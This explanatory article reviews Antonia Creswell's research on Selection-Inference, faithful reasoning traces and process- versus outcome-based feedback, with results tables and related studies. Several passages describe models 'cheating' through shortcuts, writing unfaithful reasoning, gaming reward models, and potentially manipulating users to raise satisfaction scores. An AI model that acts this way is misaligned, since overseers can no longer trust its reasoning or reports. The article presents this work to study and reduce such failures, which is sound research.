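# Antonia Creswell's research on faithful reasoning and process-based feedback in language models

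## Who is Antonia Creswell, and how does Selection-Inference make a language model reason in steps?

Antonia Creswell is a machine-learning researcher. At DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, she worked on getting language models to reason in steps that a person can read and check. In 2022 she was first author of two papers on the subject, "Selection-Inference" and "Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models", and a co-author of a third, which compares rewarding a model for right answers with rewarding it for right steps. In the first two papers, the model must derive its answer from the written reasoning, which Creswell and her co-authors present as a gain for safety.

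Creswell worked on computer vision before she studied reasoning in language models. According to a short biography on Digital Podcast, she took a master's in biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and then joined its Bio-Inspired Computer Vision Group for a doctorate. In her thesis, *Representation learning using generative models* (2019), she proposed four networks that learn compact descriptions of what images contain by learning to produce images. One encodes a face's identity separately from its attributes, so a user can edit an attribute without changing the identity. At DeepMind she moved toward models with more explicit structure. ML Anthology's publication list, *Creswell, Antonia*, includes a 2020 paper with Murray Shanahan on a network built around relations and a 2021 paper, with Creswell as first author, on predicting, object by object, how a scene changes. She then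 turned to language, and RankDBLP's *Antonia Creswell* lists at least five preprints from 2022, including "Selection-Inference".

### Prompting, fine-tuning and chain of thought

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Two common ways to adapt it to a particular task are prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the user places a few solved examples before a new problem, and the model continues the pattern without being changed. Researchers call this "5-shot" when there are five examples. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, which changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning often works better, but it needs data, and for reasoning the data must include worked steps, which are hard to find.

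In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include their reasoning. The model then writes its own reasoning before it answers, in a single pass and with access to the question throughout. This raises accuracy, but the answer need not depend on the written steps, and Wei and colleagues reported cases in which wrong steps led to a right answer.

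### What the models could not do

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, began by measuring how well models reason without help. They ran DeepMind's Gopher models, the largest of which has 280 billion parameters, on 50 tasks that involve logic. (The version that Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2023) published at the machine-learning conference ICLR counts 46, and some of its baseline scores differ too.)

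The models handled single inferences fairly well. They did worse when the context (the facts and rules that come with a question) also included irrelevant facts, when they had to supply the facts from memory, or when the answer took several steps. Across 38 multiple-choice logic tasks, the 280-billion-parameter model averaged only 13.6% above chance. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but size helped much less with logic than with other language tasks.

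In the appendix, the models were also tested on 2WikiMultiHop, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. They averaged 13.62% with no context. Adding whole Wikipedia paragraphs, both relevant and irrelevant, lowered the average to 1.47%, while supplying only the relevant facts in a structured form raised it to 35.55%. So a good part of the difficulty lay in finding the right facts before reasoning from them, which is a reason to make selection a separate step.

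### How the loop works

Selection-Inference splits each reasoning step into two calls to the same model. The input is a question q and a context C₀, a list of statements in plain English. Creswell and her coauthors assume that the context contains everything needed to answer the question, along with irrelevant statements.

The selection call comes first. Its prompt contains a few worked selections, the context and the question, and its purpose is to pick statements that together permit one inference. The obvious approach is to let the model write the statements out, but when the authors tried this, the model often invented facts. They therefore use the model only to score. For every statement x in the current context Cₜ, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the words of x as the next piece of text, and it keeps the statement with the highest total:

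selected statement = argmax over x in Cₜ of Σ log P(word of x | examples, Cₜ, q, selection so far)

The program adds the highest-scoring statement to the prompt, then scores the statements in the context again to choose the next one, usually until it has selected a preset number. Every selected statement therefore comes from the context.

The inference call then receives some example inferences and the selected statements, followed by the word "Therefore". Its prompt does not include the question or the rest of the context. The program adds the first sentence the model writes to the context as a new fact fₜ, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}. The loop repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the last inference is the answer.

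In one example from the paper, the context lists some animals and their colors: Julius is a gray swan, Bernhard is a yellow swan, and Lily is a gray frog. It also contains "brian is a lion", "brian is white" and "greg is a lion". The question is what color Greg is. In the first round, the selection is "brian is a lion" and "brian is white". The inference call, whose input doesn't mention Greg, produces the rule that lions are white, which is added to the context. In the second round, the selection pairs this rule with "greg is a lion", and the inference is "greg is white".

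A reader of this trace can see that the rule about lions is based on a single lion. In another printed example, the context has two white rhinos and one green one, and the question is about a fourth rhino, Julius. The model selects the green rhino and concludes that Julius is green. This may be a poor choice, but the trace shows which evidence the model used.

Creswell and colleagues call such a trace causal. They contrast it with post-hoc rationalization, where a model produces an explanation alongside or after its answer, and the answer would have been the same without it. Chain of thought falls between the two because the reasoning precedes the answer, but the answer need not depend on it. In Selection-Inference the answer must depend on the reasoning, since the final inference call receives only the selected statements and not the question. Creswell and colleagues also show a chain-of-thought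 error that Selection-Inference could not make. When asked for the color of Julius, a frog, the model writes that Brian is a frog and that Brian is green, although the context says that Brian is a rhino and that the other frog, Greg, is white.

A causal trace can still contain bad logic. In one of the paper's sample traces, a fine-tuned version of the system selects the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white" together with the facts that Erin is green and rough. It then infers that Erin is white, although nothing in the context establishes that Erin is smart. The conclusion is true because a different rule makes all rough things white, but this step does not prove it.

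### Results on ten tasks

The authors tested the method on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, a collection of toy problems about people moving between rooms and animals with various colors and fears. The other five came from ProofWriter, a dataset of small artificial theories, each with a statement to prove or refute in up to five steps. The method used a Gopher model with 7 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. These are the average accuracies in the conference version, with the preprint's figures where they differ:

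| How the model answers | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, writing its answer | 2.94% | 33.84% (preprint 31.19%) |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | none reported |
| Directly, choosing among options | 59.21% (preprint 57.31%) | 52.94% (preprint 51.45%) |

A small model using Selection-Inference beat a model forty times its size that used chain of thought. The smaller model answered every question correctly on bAbI's deduction task.

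The 2.94% should be read with care because the authors graded written answers by exact match. Apart from capitals and punctuation, the model's first sentence had to be identical to the expected answer, so a correct answer worded differently scored zero. On ProofWriter, where they kept only statements that are provably true or provably false, random guessing would score about 50%, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.34% when asked directly. A score that far below chance must mostly reflect the form of the output. The same model scored between 57% and 59% across the ten tasks when it only had to choose among options.

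That is nearly the same as Selection-Inference's result. Creswell and colleagues call the multiple-choice result significantly worse than their method's, which fits the preprint's figure of 57.31%, but they apparently didn't revise the wording when the figure was updated to 59.21%. They point out that their method had the harder task of writing the answer. The best-supported improvement is about 17 percentage points over chain of thought in the same model.

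The scoring on ProofWriter favored Selection-Inference. The program labels a statement true if one of the derived facts matches it and false otherwise, so a run that derives nothing useful still gets every false statement right. With prompting alone, the method averaged 57.93% on these tasks. If about half of the statements are false, that is not far above the roughly 50% that the labeling rule would score by itself.

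The conference version also rates the reasoning, since accurate final answers were only part of the aim. Two of the authors read traces for 50 random problems from each of the five bAbI tasks. They judged 60% of the method's selections valid, against 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of its inferences correct, against 38%. The results varied widely by task. On the deduction task, both of the method's scores were 100%. On the task that requires three supporting facts, 12% of its selections were valid and 2% of its inferences correct, against 4% and 2% for chain of thought. Raters who did not write the paper would be better, but it is believable that the method's inferences were usually correct when it could find the right facts.

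Fine-tuning also suggests that selection is harder than inference. The ProofWriter dataset includes correct proofs, so Creswell and her colleagues could train one copy of the model on single selections and another on single inferences. To keep the selection model from inventing facts, they had it output sentence labels ("sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1") and let the program look up the sentences. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps, while the selection model trained for 40,000 steps and exceeded 80% for most proof depths. Together they reached 78.95% on ProofWriter, 21 percentage points above the version that used prompting alone. Their reasoning traces were also much closer to the correct proofs than those of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write all the steps in one go.

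### Where the method broke down

Creswell and colleagues say Selection-Inference fails mainly at the selection step. Early selections in a long proof are the hardest, because it takes planning to recognize that a fact is worth deriving when it doesn't bear directly on the question. With prompting alone, the method clearly beat the baselines on ProofWriter problems of depth zero and one, but its advantage shrank as the proofs got longer.

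The system also had no mechanism for deciding when to stop. Creswell and her colleagues set the number of rounds to match the problem, so a proof of depth three got three rounds. This effectively gave the system part of the solution, and outside a benchmark nobody would know the number. Extra rounds helped on problems of depth one, where the model sometimes recovered from a mistake. They helped less at depth two, because the selections varied too little from round to round. In one sample trace, the system derives "The lion is green", selects the same two statements again, derives the same conclusion and runs out of rounds one step short of the answer.

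Recovery from errors, which the authors list as a strength, also looks weaker on close reading. In their example, again about Greg the lion, the first round produces a true but useless inference, that swans are often gray. The second produces "lions are often white", and the printed trace ends there because this task allows two rounds. The answer is graded on the last word of the last inference, so "white" counts as correct, although no step mentions Greg.

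In August 2022, Creswell and Shanahan extended Selection-Inference with a learned stopping rule and a search over alternative reasoning traces. Other groups tried to fix the same weaknesses with different methods.

### Reasoning backward, and planning ahead

Today's leading models handle deductions much longer than the five steps at which these systems struggled, so the comparisons below are of historical interest, but they show what was wrong with the 2022 design.

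Selection-Inference reasons forward, starting from the facts and deriving new ones to try to reach the goal. Classical logic programs often work backward from the goal. They look for a rule that would establish it, then try to prove that rule's conditions in the same way. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a backward reasoner at Google by prompting PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and compared it with Selection-Inference.

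They found that Selection-Inference often repeated inferences when it missed an existing proof on ProofWriter problems of depth five. Only 29% of these runs made five different inferences, while 10% made just two distinct ones and 7% made the same inference five times. Repetition could well be less common over all runs, since these figures cover only failed ones.

A second problem is that each inference adds a statement to the context, which enlarges the search. If the context starts with n statements, the k-th inference has to pick from n + k − 1. Kazemi and colleagues tested whether this matters on PrOntoQA, a dataset of proofs about fictional creatures, again using failed runs on provable goals of depth five. Later inferences were less likely to belong to the correct proof. Early misses may account for some of that decline, because later steps of a proof build on earlier ones. Kazemi and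 colleagues also point out that the method selects statements one at a time, so if the first choice is wrong, no second choice can fix the pair.

In relative terms, the backward reasoner's accuracy was 56% higher than Selection-Inference's on the deepest ProofWriter problems, which this time included statements that could be neither proved nor refuted, and 113% higher on the deepest PrOntoQA problems. It also made 3.8 times fewer calls to the model at depth one and 11.8 times fewer at depth five. Kazemi and colleagues did confirm the complaint about chain of thought that had motivated Creswell's work. Of 50 ProofWriter problems that chain of thought had answered correctly, only 28% came with a correct proof, and the most common error was inventing facts or rules.

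Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, kept the forward direction and added foresight. Their system proposes several selections at each step. For each candidate it plays out a few further steps, and a separate checking model estimates how likely each resulting statement is to establish the goal. The candidate's score is then

log P(selection) + α · max log P(goal follows from an imagined future statement)

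where α sets the weight of the look-ahead. On PrOntoQA they used GPT-3.5, which did not reveal its probabilities, so there the look-ahead decided alone. At depth one, Selection-Inference scored 92% and chain of thought 76%. At depth three the order reversed, with 65% against 72%, and at depth five Selection-Inference was down to 53% on a task with two possible answers. With planning, the scores at the three depths were 92%, 81% and 70%.

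Planning created a new problem. A search for arguments that the checking model accepts will also find bad arguments that it accepts by mistake. Zhao and colleagues measured this with small models on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements with human-written proofs, averaging accuracy over all the thresholds at which the system might accept a proof. Planning raised accuracy on provable goals from 0.42 to 0.86 but lowered it on unprovable goals from 0.78 to 0.54. The researchers then retrained the checking model on the bogus proofs the search had found, which raised accuracy on unprovable goals to 0.82 and left accuracy on provable ones intact.

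## When is a reasoning trace faithful, and how close did the 2022 system come?

Creswell and Shanahan defined what they wanted from a reasoning trace in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) before describing their extension of Selection-Inference. They adapted their four definitions from textbook logic.

### Steps, traces, connection and validity

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩. The selection s is a set of statements, and the inference i is a single statement.
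2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the context and T is a sequence of steps ⟨s₀, i₀⟩, ⟨s₁, i₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, iₙ⟩.
3. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection sₖ either belongs to C or is an earlier inference iⱼ, with j < k.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

A system reasons faithfully, in their sense, if its computations mirror this definition of validity.

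Their opening example is a multiple-choice question about how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The context contains three facts: a runway is a pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and more pathways usually mean less congestion. The system selects the first two and infers that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. From this and the third fact, it concludes that congestion usually falls as an airport gets more runways, which matches the option of adding runways. The trace is connected, because every selected statement is either in the context or an earlier inference. It is also valid by everyday standards, though under strict logic a rule about pathways in general might not have to hold for runways.

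A trace can be connected without being valid. One in the paper's appendix, on the question of whether Gary is smart, has the same fault as the earlier trace about Erin. The system selects two statements from the context, that Gary is kind and that "If someone is red and kind then they are smart". It then infers that Gary is smart, although no step establishes that he is red. A longer chain of rules would have established that he is.

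### Two meanings of "faithful"

Most research on explanations uses "faithful" differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and trace the term "faithful" back to 1985. Later studies of chain of thought also use the word in this sense.

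A trace can be faithful in one sense but not the other. If someone guesses that a theorem is true and then writes a correct proof, the reasoning is valid, but the proof doesn't show how they reached their belief. The trace about Gary accurately records which statements went into each call to the model and what came out, but its logic is bad.

Creswell and Shanahan's system can reasonably be called faithful in the reporting sense too, at the level of the whole program, because its answer comes from the last inference in the trace. But each call still runs a large neural network, and the trace doesn't explain why the network picked those statements or drew that conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They give the example of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. Many researchers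 treated attention weights as explanations until experiments cast doubt on them.

### Do models reason from the context?

Creswell and Shanahan wanted traces partly because a model may answer from what it absorbed in training rather than from the context. They cite *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022), which Creswell co-authored. A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter influences judgments about its logic. For example, people often accept the argument that all students read, some people who read write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although both arguments have the same form and are invalid.

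Dasgupta and colleagues gave arguments of this kind to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Without solved examples in the prompt, it accepted most arguments with believable conclusions and rejected most with unbelievable ones, largely regardless of whether the arguments were valid. Adding solved examples made from nonsense words reduced this bias but did not remove it. When the model instead had to choose the valid conclusion from all the possible ones, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and believability made little difference.

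This is somewhat indirect evidence that models neglect the context, because the task was to judge arguments, not to answer questions from supplied facts. But it raises a problem for anyone who relies on people to check traces. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that people may struggle to notice such errors because they share the models' biases. A reader could easily approve a bad step if its conclusion sounds true.

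Content effects persisted in the next models. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found them on syllogisms in human participants and in every model they tested, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Step-by-step reasoning reduces them a lot, though. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi measured how much accuracy a model gains when belief and logic agree, on a scale from 0 (belief has no effect) to 1 (belief decides everything). Qwen3-14B, an open model, scored 0.213 when it answered directly and 0.014 when it reasoned first.

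Newer models also usually follow a document they are given, even when it contradicts what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on such documents. Most followed the document at least 95% of the time, although a Llama model did so only 72% of the time for well-known facts. The doubt that motivated the 2022 system therefore applies less strongly today.

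### Four components and the shortcuts they block

The system has four parts, each a copy of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned them separately on worked proofs and never trained the whole system to get answers right. This removes one way that training could lead the parts to develop shortcuts together.

As in the fine-tuned version of Selection-Inference, the selection model outputs sentence labels, so it can choose irrelevant sentences but cannot make up facts.

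The inference model is still not given the question. If it were, it could write whatever conclusion would answer it. Creswell and Shanahan saw this happen with EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that is given the claim to be proved and writes the whole proof. Asked whether the dog does not chase the dog, it ended one proof with the rule that nice things chase the cow and the statement that the dog chases the cow. From these it concluded that the dog does not chase the dog, which answers the question but does not follow from the premises.

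The halter replaces the fixed number of rounds in Selection-Inference and works in two stages. After each inference, it receives the question and the inference and outputs whether it can answer. If the output is "No", the loop continues. If the output is "Yes", the halter receives the inference and the answer options, but not the question, and picks the option that best matches the inference. The two stages are meant to make the halter use the last inference instead of its own knowledge. If the system reaches the maximum number of steps without halting, it returns "Unknown".

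On ProofWriter, the halter has only one stage, and its input includes the question. Creswell and Shanahan consider this safe because every statement in the dataset also appears in negated form, so answering from the question alone would be no better than chance.

The value function estimates whether the latest step of a partial trace is correct. For training, Creswell and Shanahan took steps from reference proofs as correct examples. To make incorrect ones, they swapped a supporting statement for a random one from the context and had the inference model draw a conclusion. A trace's score is

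log P("correct" | context, question, trace so far)

The program uses these scores in a beam search, which keeps several candidate traces. It generates P possible first steps and keeps the best B. It then generates P continuations of each, scores all B × P traces, keeps the best B, and repeats until every remaining trace has halted. If one trace begins with a bad selection, the search can still reach a good answer through a better trace that it kept.

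### How accurate was it?

Creswell and Shanahan tested the system on ProofWriter problems that need one, two, three or five steps. They also used EntailmentBankQA, their own adaptation of a set of grade-school science questions with written proofs. The easier version provides only the facts needed for the proof, and the harder version adds distractors.

They compared the system with EntailmentWriter, which they extended to give answers, and with a single model trained to write a proof and then an answer. They also compared it with a model that writes only the proof, combined with the system's halter and search. All the models had 7 billion parameters.

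| System | ProofWriter, all depths | ProofWriter, depth 5 | Science, easier | Science, harder | Problems with invented facts, science, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 53.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Proof and answer from one model | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% | 60% |
| Proof from one model, with halter | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% | 23% |
| The same, with search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 40% |
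| Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| The same, with search (full system) | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 0% |

The full system did much better than the two baselines that produce their own answers. Search helped most on long proofs, raising accuracy at depth five from 38.4% to 63.4%. That is still a modest score for true-or-false questions, but the system can also answer "Unknown", which counts as an error here. When Creswell and Shanahan left those cases out, accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth of ProofWriter, and 87.5% and 83.7% on the two versions of the science questions. A system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong is useful where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

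Comparison with the proof-only model suggests that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the halter and the search, not from splitting each step into selection and inference. With the halter but no search, the proof-only model slightly outperformed Selection-Inference on ProofWriter and beat it on both science tasks. With search added, the two systems were close, and the proof-only model was ahead on the harder science questions, at 76.2% against 72.9%.

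The split provides a connected trace. The proof-only model invented facts in 40% of the harder science problems, while the full system did so in none. On the easier version, the full system invented facts in 1% of problems, which Creswell and Shanahan attribute to badly formatted selections that a program could filter out.

On the harder questions, search also increased the share of problems in which the proof-only model invented facts, from 23% to 40%. This may be because every incorrect step in the value function's training data used real statements from the context, so none was wrong because of an invented fact. Zhao and colleagues later had a similar problem when their search found bad arguments that their checking model accepted.

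### The tests for cheating

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings and reference answers cannot show whether an explanation reports a model's real reasoning, since both measure what people think the reasoning should be. A better test is to change something and see whether the output changes too. Creswell and Shanahan ran this kind of test on the system without search, removing the information needed for a proof.

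For the science questions, Creswell and Shanahan replaced each question's context with one from another problem. Their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 30.0% for the model that writes a proof and an answer, and from 50.0% to 23.0% for EntailmentWriter.

Creswell and Shanahan attribute the baselines' scores to "cheating" or chance. Chance could account for most of them, because the questions typically have four options and guessing would score about 25%. Their system could score lower because it could return "Unknown". The result is good evidence that the system declines to answer when the context is useless, but weaker evidence that the baselines were answering from memory.

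On ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules needed for each proof but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. Their system scored 29.5% without the facts and 78.3% with them. The model that writes a proof and an answer went from 61.2% to 65.5%, and EntailmentWriter from 53.4% to 53.5%. The baselines evidently made almost no use of the facts. EntailmentWriter scored close to chance either way, so it was doing little reasoning that removing the facts could disrupt.

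The system returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases, as it should have. It gave an answer in the other 30.3%, and nearly all of those answers were correct (29.5% of all cases). Valid reasoning can't explain that, because the facts were missing, and guessing would have been right only about half the time.

The most likely explanation is that the system sometimes finds a rule whose conclusion matches the question and ignores the rule's conditions, a shortcut that Creswell and Shanahan suspect in one of the baselines. The selection model is given the question, so it can find such a rule. The trace about Gary shows that the inference model sometimes states a rule's conclusion when only some of its conditions hold. If this is right, the design made the shortcut less common but did not eliminate it.

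### What the design guarantees

Creswell and Shanahan say their system is guaranteed to produce valid traces if every inference is correct. The sentence labels ensure that the steps in a trace are connected, but hiding the question from the inference model and filtering traces with the value function only encourage correct inferences.

On ProofWriter, the inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time at every depth. On the science questions, 64% of its inferences passed an automatic test of similarity to the reference sentence. This test is rough because it can reject a correct inference with different wording or accept a wrong one with similar wording. Creswell and Shanahan supplied correct selections in both cases, so the figures don't measure how the model behaves when the selected statements don't support a conclusion.

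The printed traces suggest that the system often draws conclusions that don't follow from the facts it selected. Of the ten ProofWriter traces with the highest value scores, three satisfy a rule by treating two animals as one. In one trace, the rule requires something that is green and needs the mouse, but the system applies it to a green dog and a bald eagle that needs the mouse. All three traces end in the right answer, and the value function gave each a probability of being correct above 99.99%.

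It also gave low scores to valid traces. Four of the five lowest-scoring traces match the reference proofs exactly, and the fifth is the one about Gary. These are only 15 traces from the two extremes, so they are weak evidence about the average, but a high score clearly doesn't prove that a trace is valid.

The halter's choice also doesn't always depend on the trace. One science question is about what kind of air forms over the ocean near the equator, with options that combine moist or dry with warm or cool. The last inference is only that the air would be warm, but the halter chooses "moist and warm". It may have guessed or used knowledge from outside the trace that ocean air is moist. The halter also makes mistakes. When Creswell and Shanahan gave it the reference proofs for the science questions, it chose the right answer 88.8% of the time.

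One way to get stronger guarantees is to use conventional logic software for the inference step. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a small language model translates syllogisms into formulas, and a theorem prover does the inference. The prover's results are reliable for the formulas, but the translation may be wrong, and many everyday inferences are hard to express in formal logic.

Like its predecessor, the system needs someone to supply a complete context. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that one is unlikely to be available in most real settings, and they leave retrieving facts to future work. Validity is relative to the context, so if the context contains false statements, a valid trace can end in a false conclusion.

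The remaining gap is in selection. The selection model takes the question as input, including any answer options, so its prior beliefs can influence which facts it picks. This does little harm when the context is consistent and every step is valid, because the proof holds regardless of why the system looked for it. It matters more when the evidence is mixed, as with the white and green rhinos in the earlier Selection-Inference paper. There a model could select only the facts that support the answer it was already likely to give, and the trace would not show why it left out the rest. The random-context and missing-facts tests would not detect this, because they remove needed information rather than provide evidence for two different answers.

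## Should a model be rewarded for its answer or for its steps?

Creswell and Shanahan trained each part of their system on worked proofs and never rewarded the whole system for right answers. Three months later, in November 2022, Creswell co-authored *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022), which compares the effects of training language models on school mathematics with feedback on the final answer or on the steps. Creswell is seventh of the paper's nine authors, all at DeepMind, and the first three, Jonathan Uesato, Nate Kushman and Ramana Kumar, contributed equally.

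Outcome-based feedback depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process-based feedback depends on whether each step is right. People had already drawn this distinction in blog posts and informal discussion. Uesato and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization, who argued in April 2022 for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. For many important questions, such as questions about long-range plans, nobody can check the result in time, so the main reason to trust an answer is that it came from sound steps.

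### How the experiment worked

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can grade the answers, but people have to grade the steps. Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems a system gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They measured the two separately because bad reasoning is easy to filter out only when it ends in a wrong answer.

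All the systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the process-based approach, the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate the human solutions. For the outcome-based approach, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that were rewarded. The model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A program kept the solutions with the right final answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They ran this cycle five times. The outcome-based approach requires one to four tokens (pieces of words) of human labeling per problem, compared with hundreds for imitation.

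Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. An outcome-trained reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. A step-trained one learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct, and its labels had to come from people. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something false or that made the right solution unreachable unless the model undid it. All earlier steps counted as correct, and everything from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. This process produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

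That dataset is small, so the researchers started the step-trained reward model from the parameters of the outcome-trained one, which had already learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems. A comparison of the two is therefore partly a comparison of one model before and after further training.

A reward model can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and it can also help choose among finished solutions. For the second use, each solution's score counts as a weighted vote for its answer:

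chosen answer = argmax over f of Σ p(yᵢ), summed over the solutions yᵢ whose final answer is f

Here p(yᵢ) is the reward model's estimate that solution yᵢ is correct. Suppose that six solutions get these invented scores:

| Final answer | Scores of the solutions that reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A simple majority vote would choose 12, and picking the best-scoring solution would give 20. Weighted voting chooses 18 and displays the solution that scored 0.8.

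### Similar answers, different steps

These are the main results. The low end of each range counts a solution as wrong only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it as wrong if either did.

| Training | How the system picks a solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
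| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |
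| Imitation, then reinforcement on step-trained scores | Step-trained reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

Without a reward model, the outcome-based model got about as many final answers wrong as the process-based one (23.5% against 22.3%), but its trace error was much higher (19.8% against 11.4%). One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The outcome-based model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but it shows the kind of mistake that rewarding final answers leaves uncorrected.

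Using the outcome-trained reward model to choose among the imitation model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, although its training labels didn't show which steps were wrong. When Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with both sets of labels, they matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Some of that gap is expected, because an outcome label marks a good first step as "incorrect" if the solution goes wrong later. But the predictions also matched the step labels more closely on the last step, where no later mistake is possible. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally.

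This makes the case for human step labels weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Reinforcement learning against the outcome-trained reward model, with no human-written steps beyond the five examples, reached 5.5% trace error. The best system overall learned from human solutions but used no step labels. It had 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier systems.

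Reward models were also used to decide when to abstain. When the imitation model with the step-trained reward model skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest reward scores, its final-answer error fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. Error fell only threefold for the model trained on final answers, possibly because reward models indicate confidence more reliably when the steps are mostly sound.

The trace errors are too noisy to rank the best systems. Raters checked 200 solutions per system, so the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. For the best system, the two raters never agreed that a solution was wrong. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions overall, but since most solutions were fine, much of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. The paper prints five solutions from the outcome-based model that were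 marked as having errors, but the authors would accept one of them, which a rater had rejected over a blank line. The large gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is more believable, since the outcome-based model did worse at both ends of the range.

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favorable case for outcome-based feedback, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains a bad step may improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports both the finding and the warning. Models trained to judge solutions, and rewarded only for the final verdict, also got better at locating the first wrong step. On agent tasks, where a model carries out a series of operations, the gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, at about 5 percentage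 points for two reasoning models and 2.5 for a model without extended reasoning. Agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no visibly wrong step to find.

### Eighty times as many labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using stronger models built on GPT-4, harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, and about 800,000 step labels. They chose to label solutions that had wrong answers but that their current reward model rated highly, since each had to contain a step the model had scored wrongly. In a smaller experiment, labels chosen this way were about 2.6 times as effective as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

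The step-trained reward model scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it was used to choose among many solutions per problem, the chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than with an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9% for the step-trained model, 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

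Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and the near-tie of 2022 to scale. In their data, a little process-based feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome-based feedback, and process-based feedback did better as the number of labels grew. Step labels also did better at every dataset size in a controlled comparison, where smaller reward models learned from identical solutions and a large reward model replaced the human labelers. They call the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they consider safer also performed better.

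However, they deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, and used their reward model only to choose among finished ones. This left out a crucial test, because a model trained against a reward model has many chances to find solutions that score well without being good. Choosing from a fixed set gives far fewer such chances.
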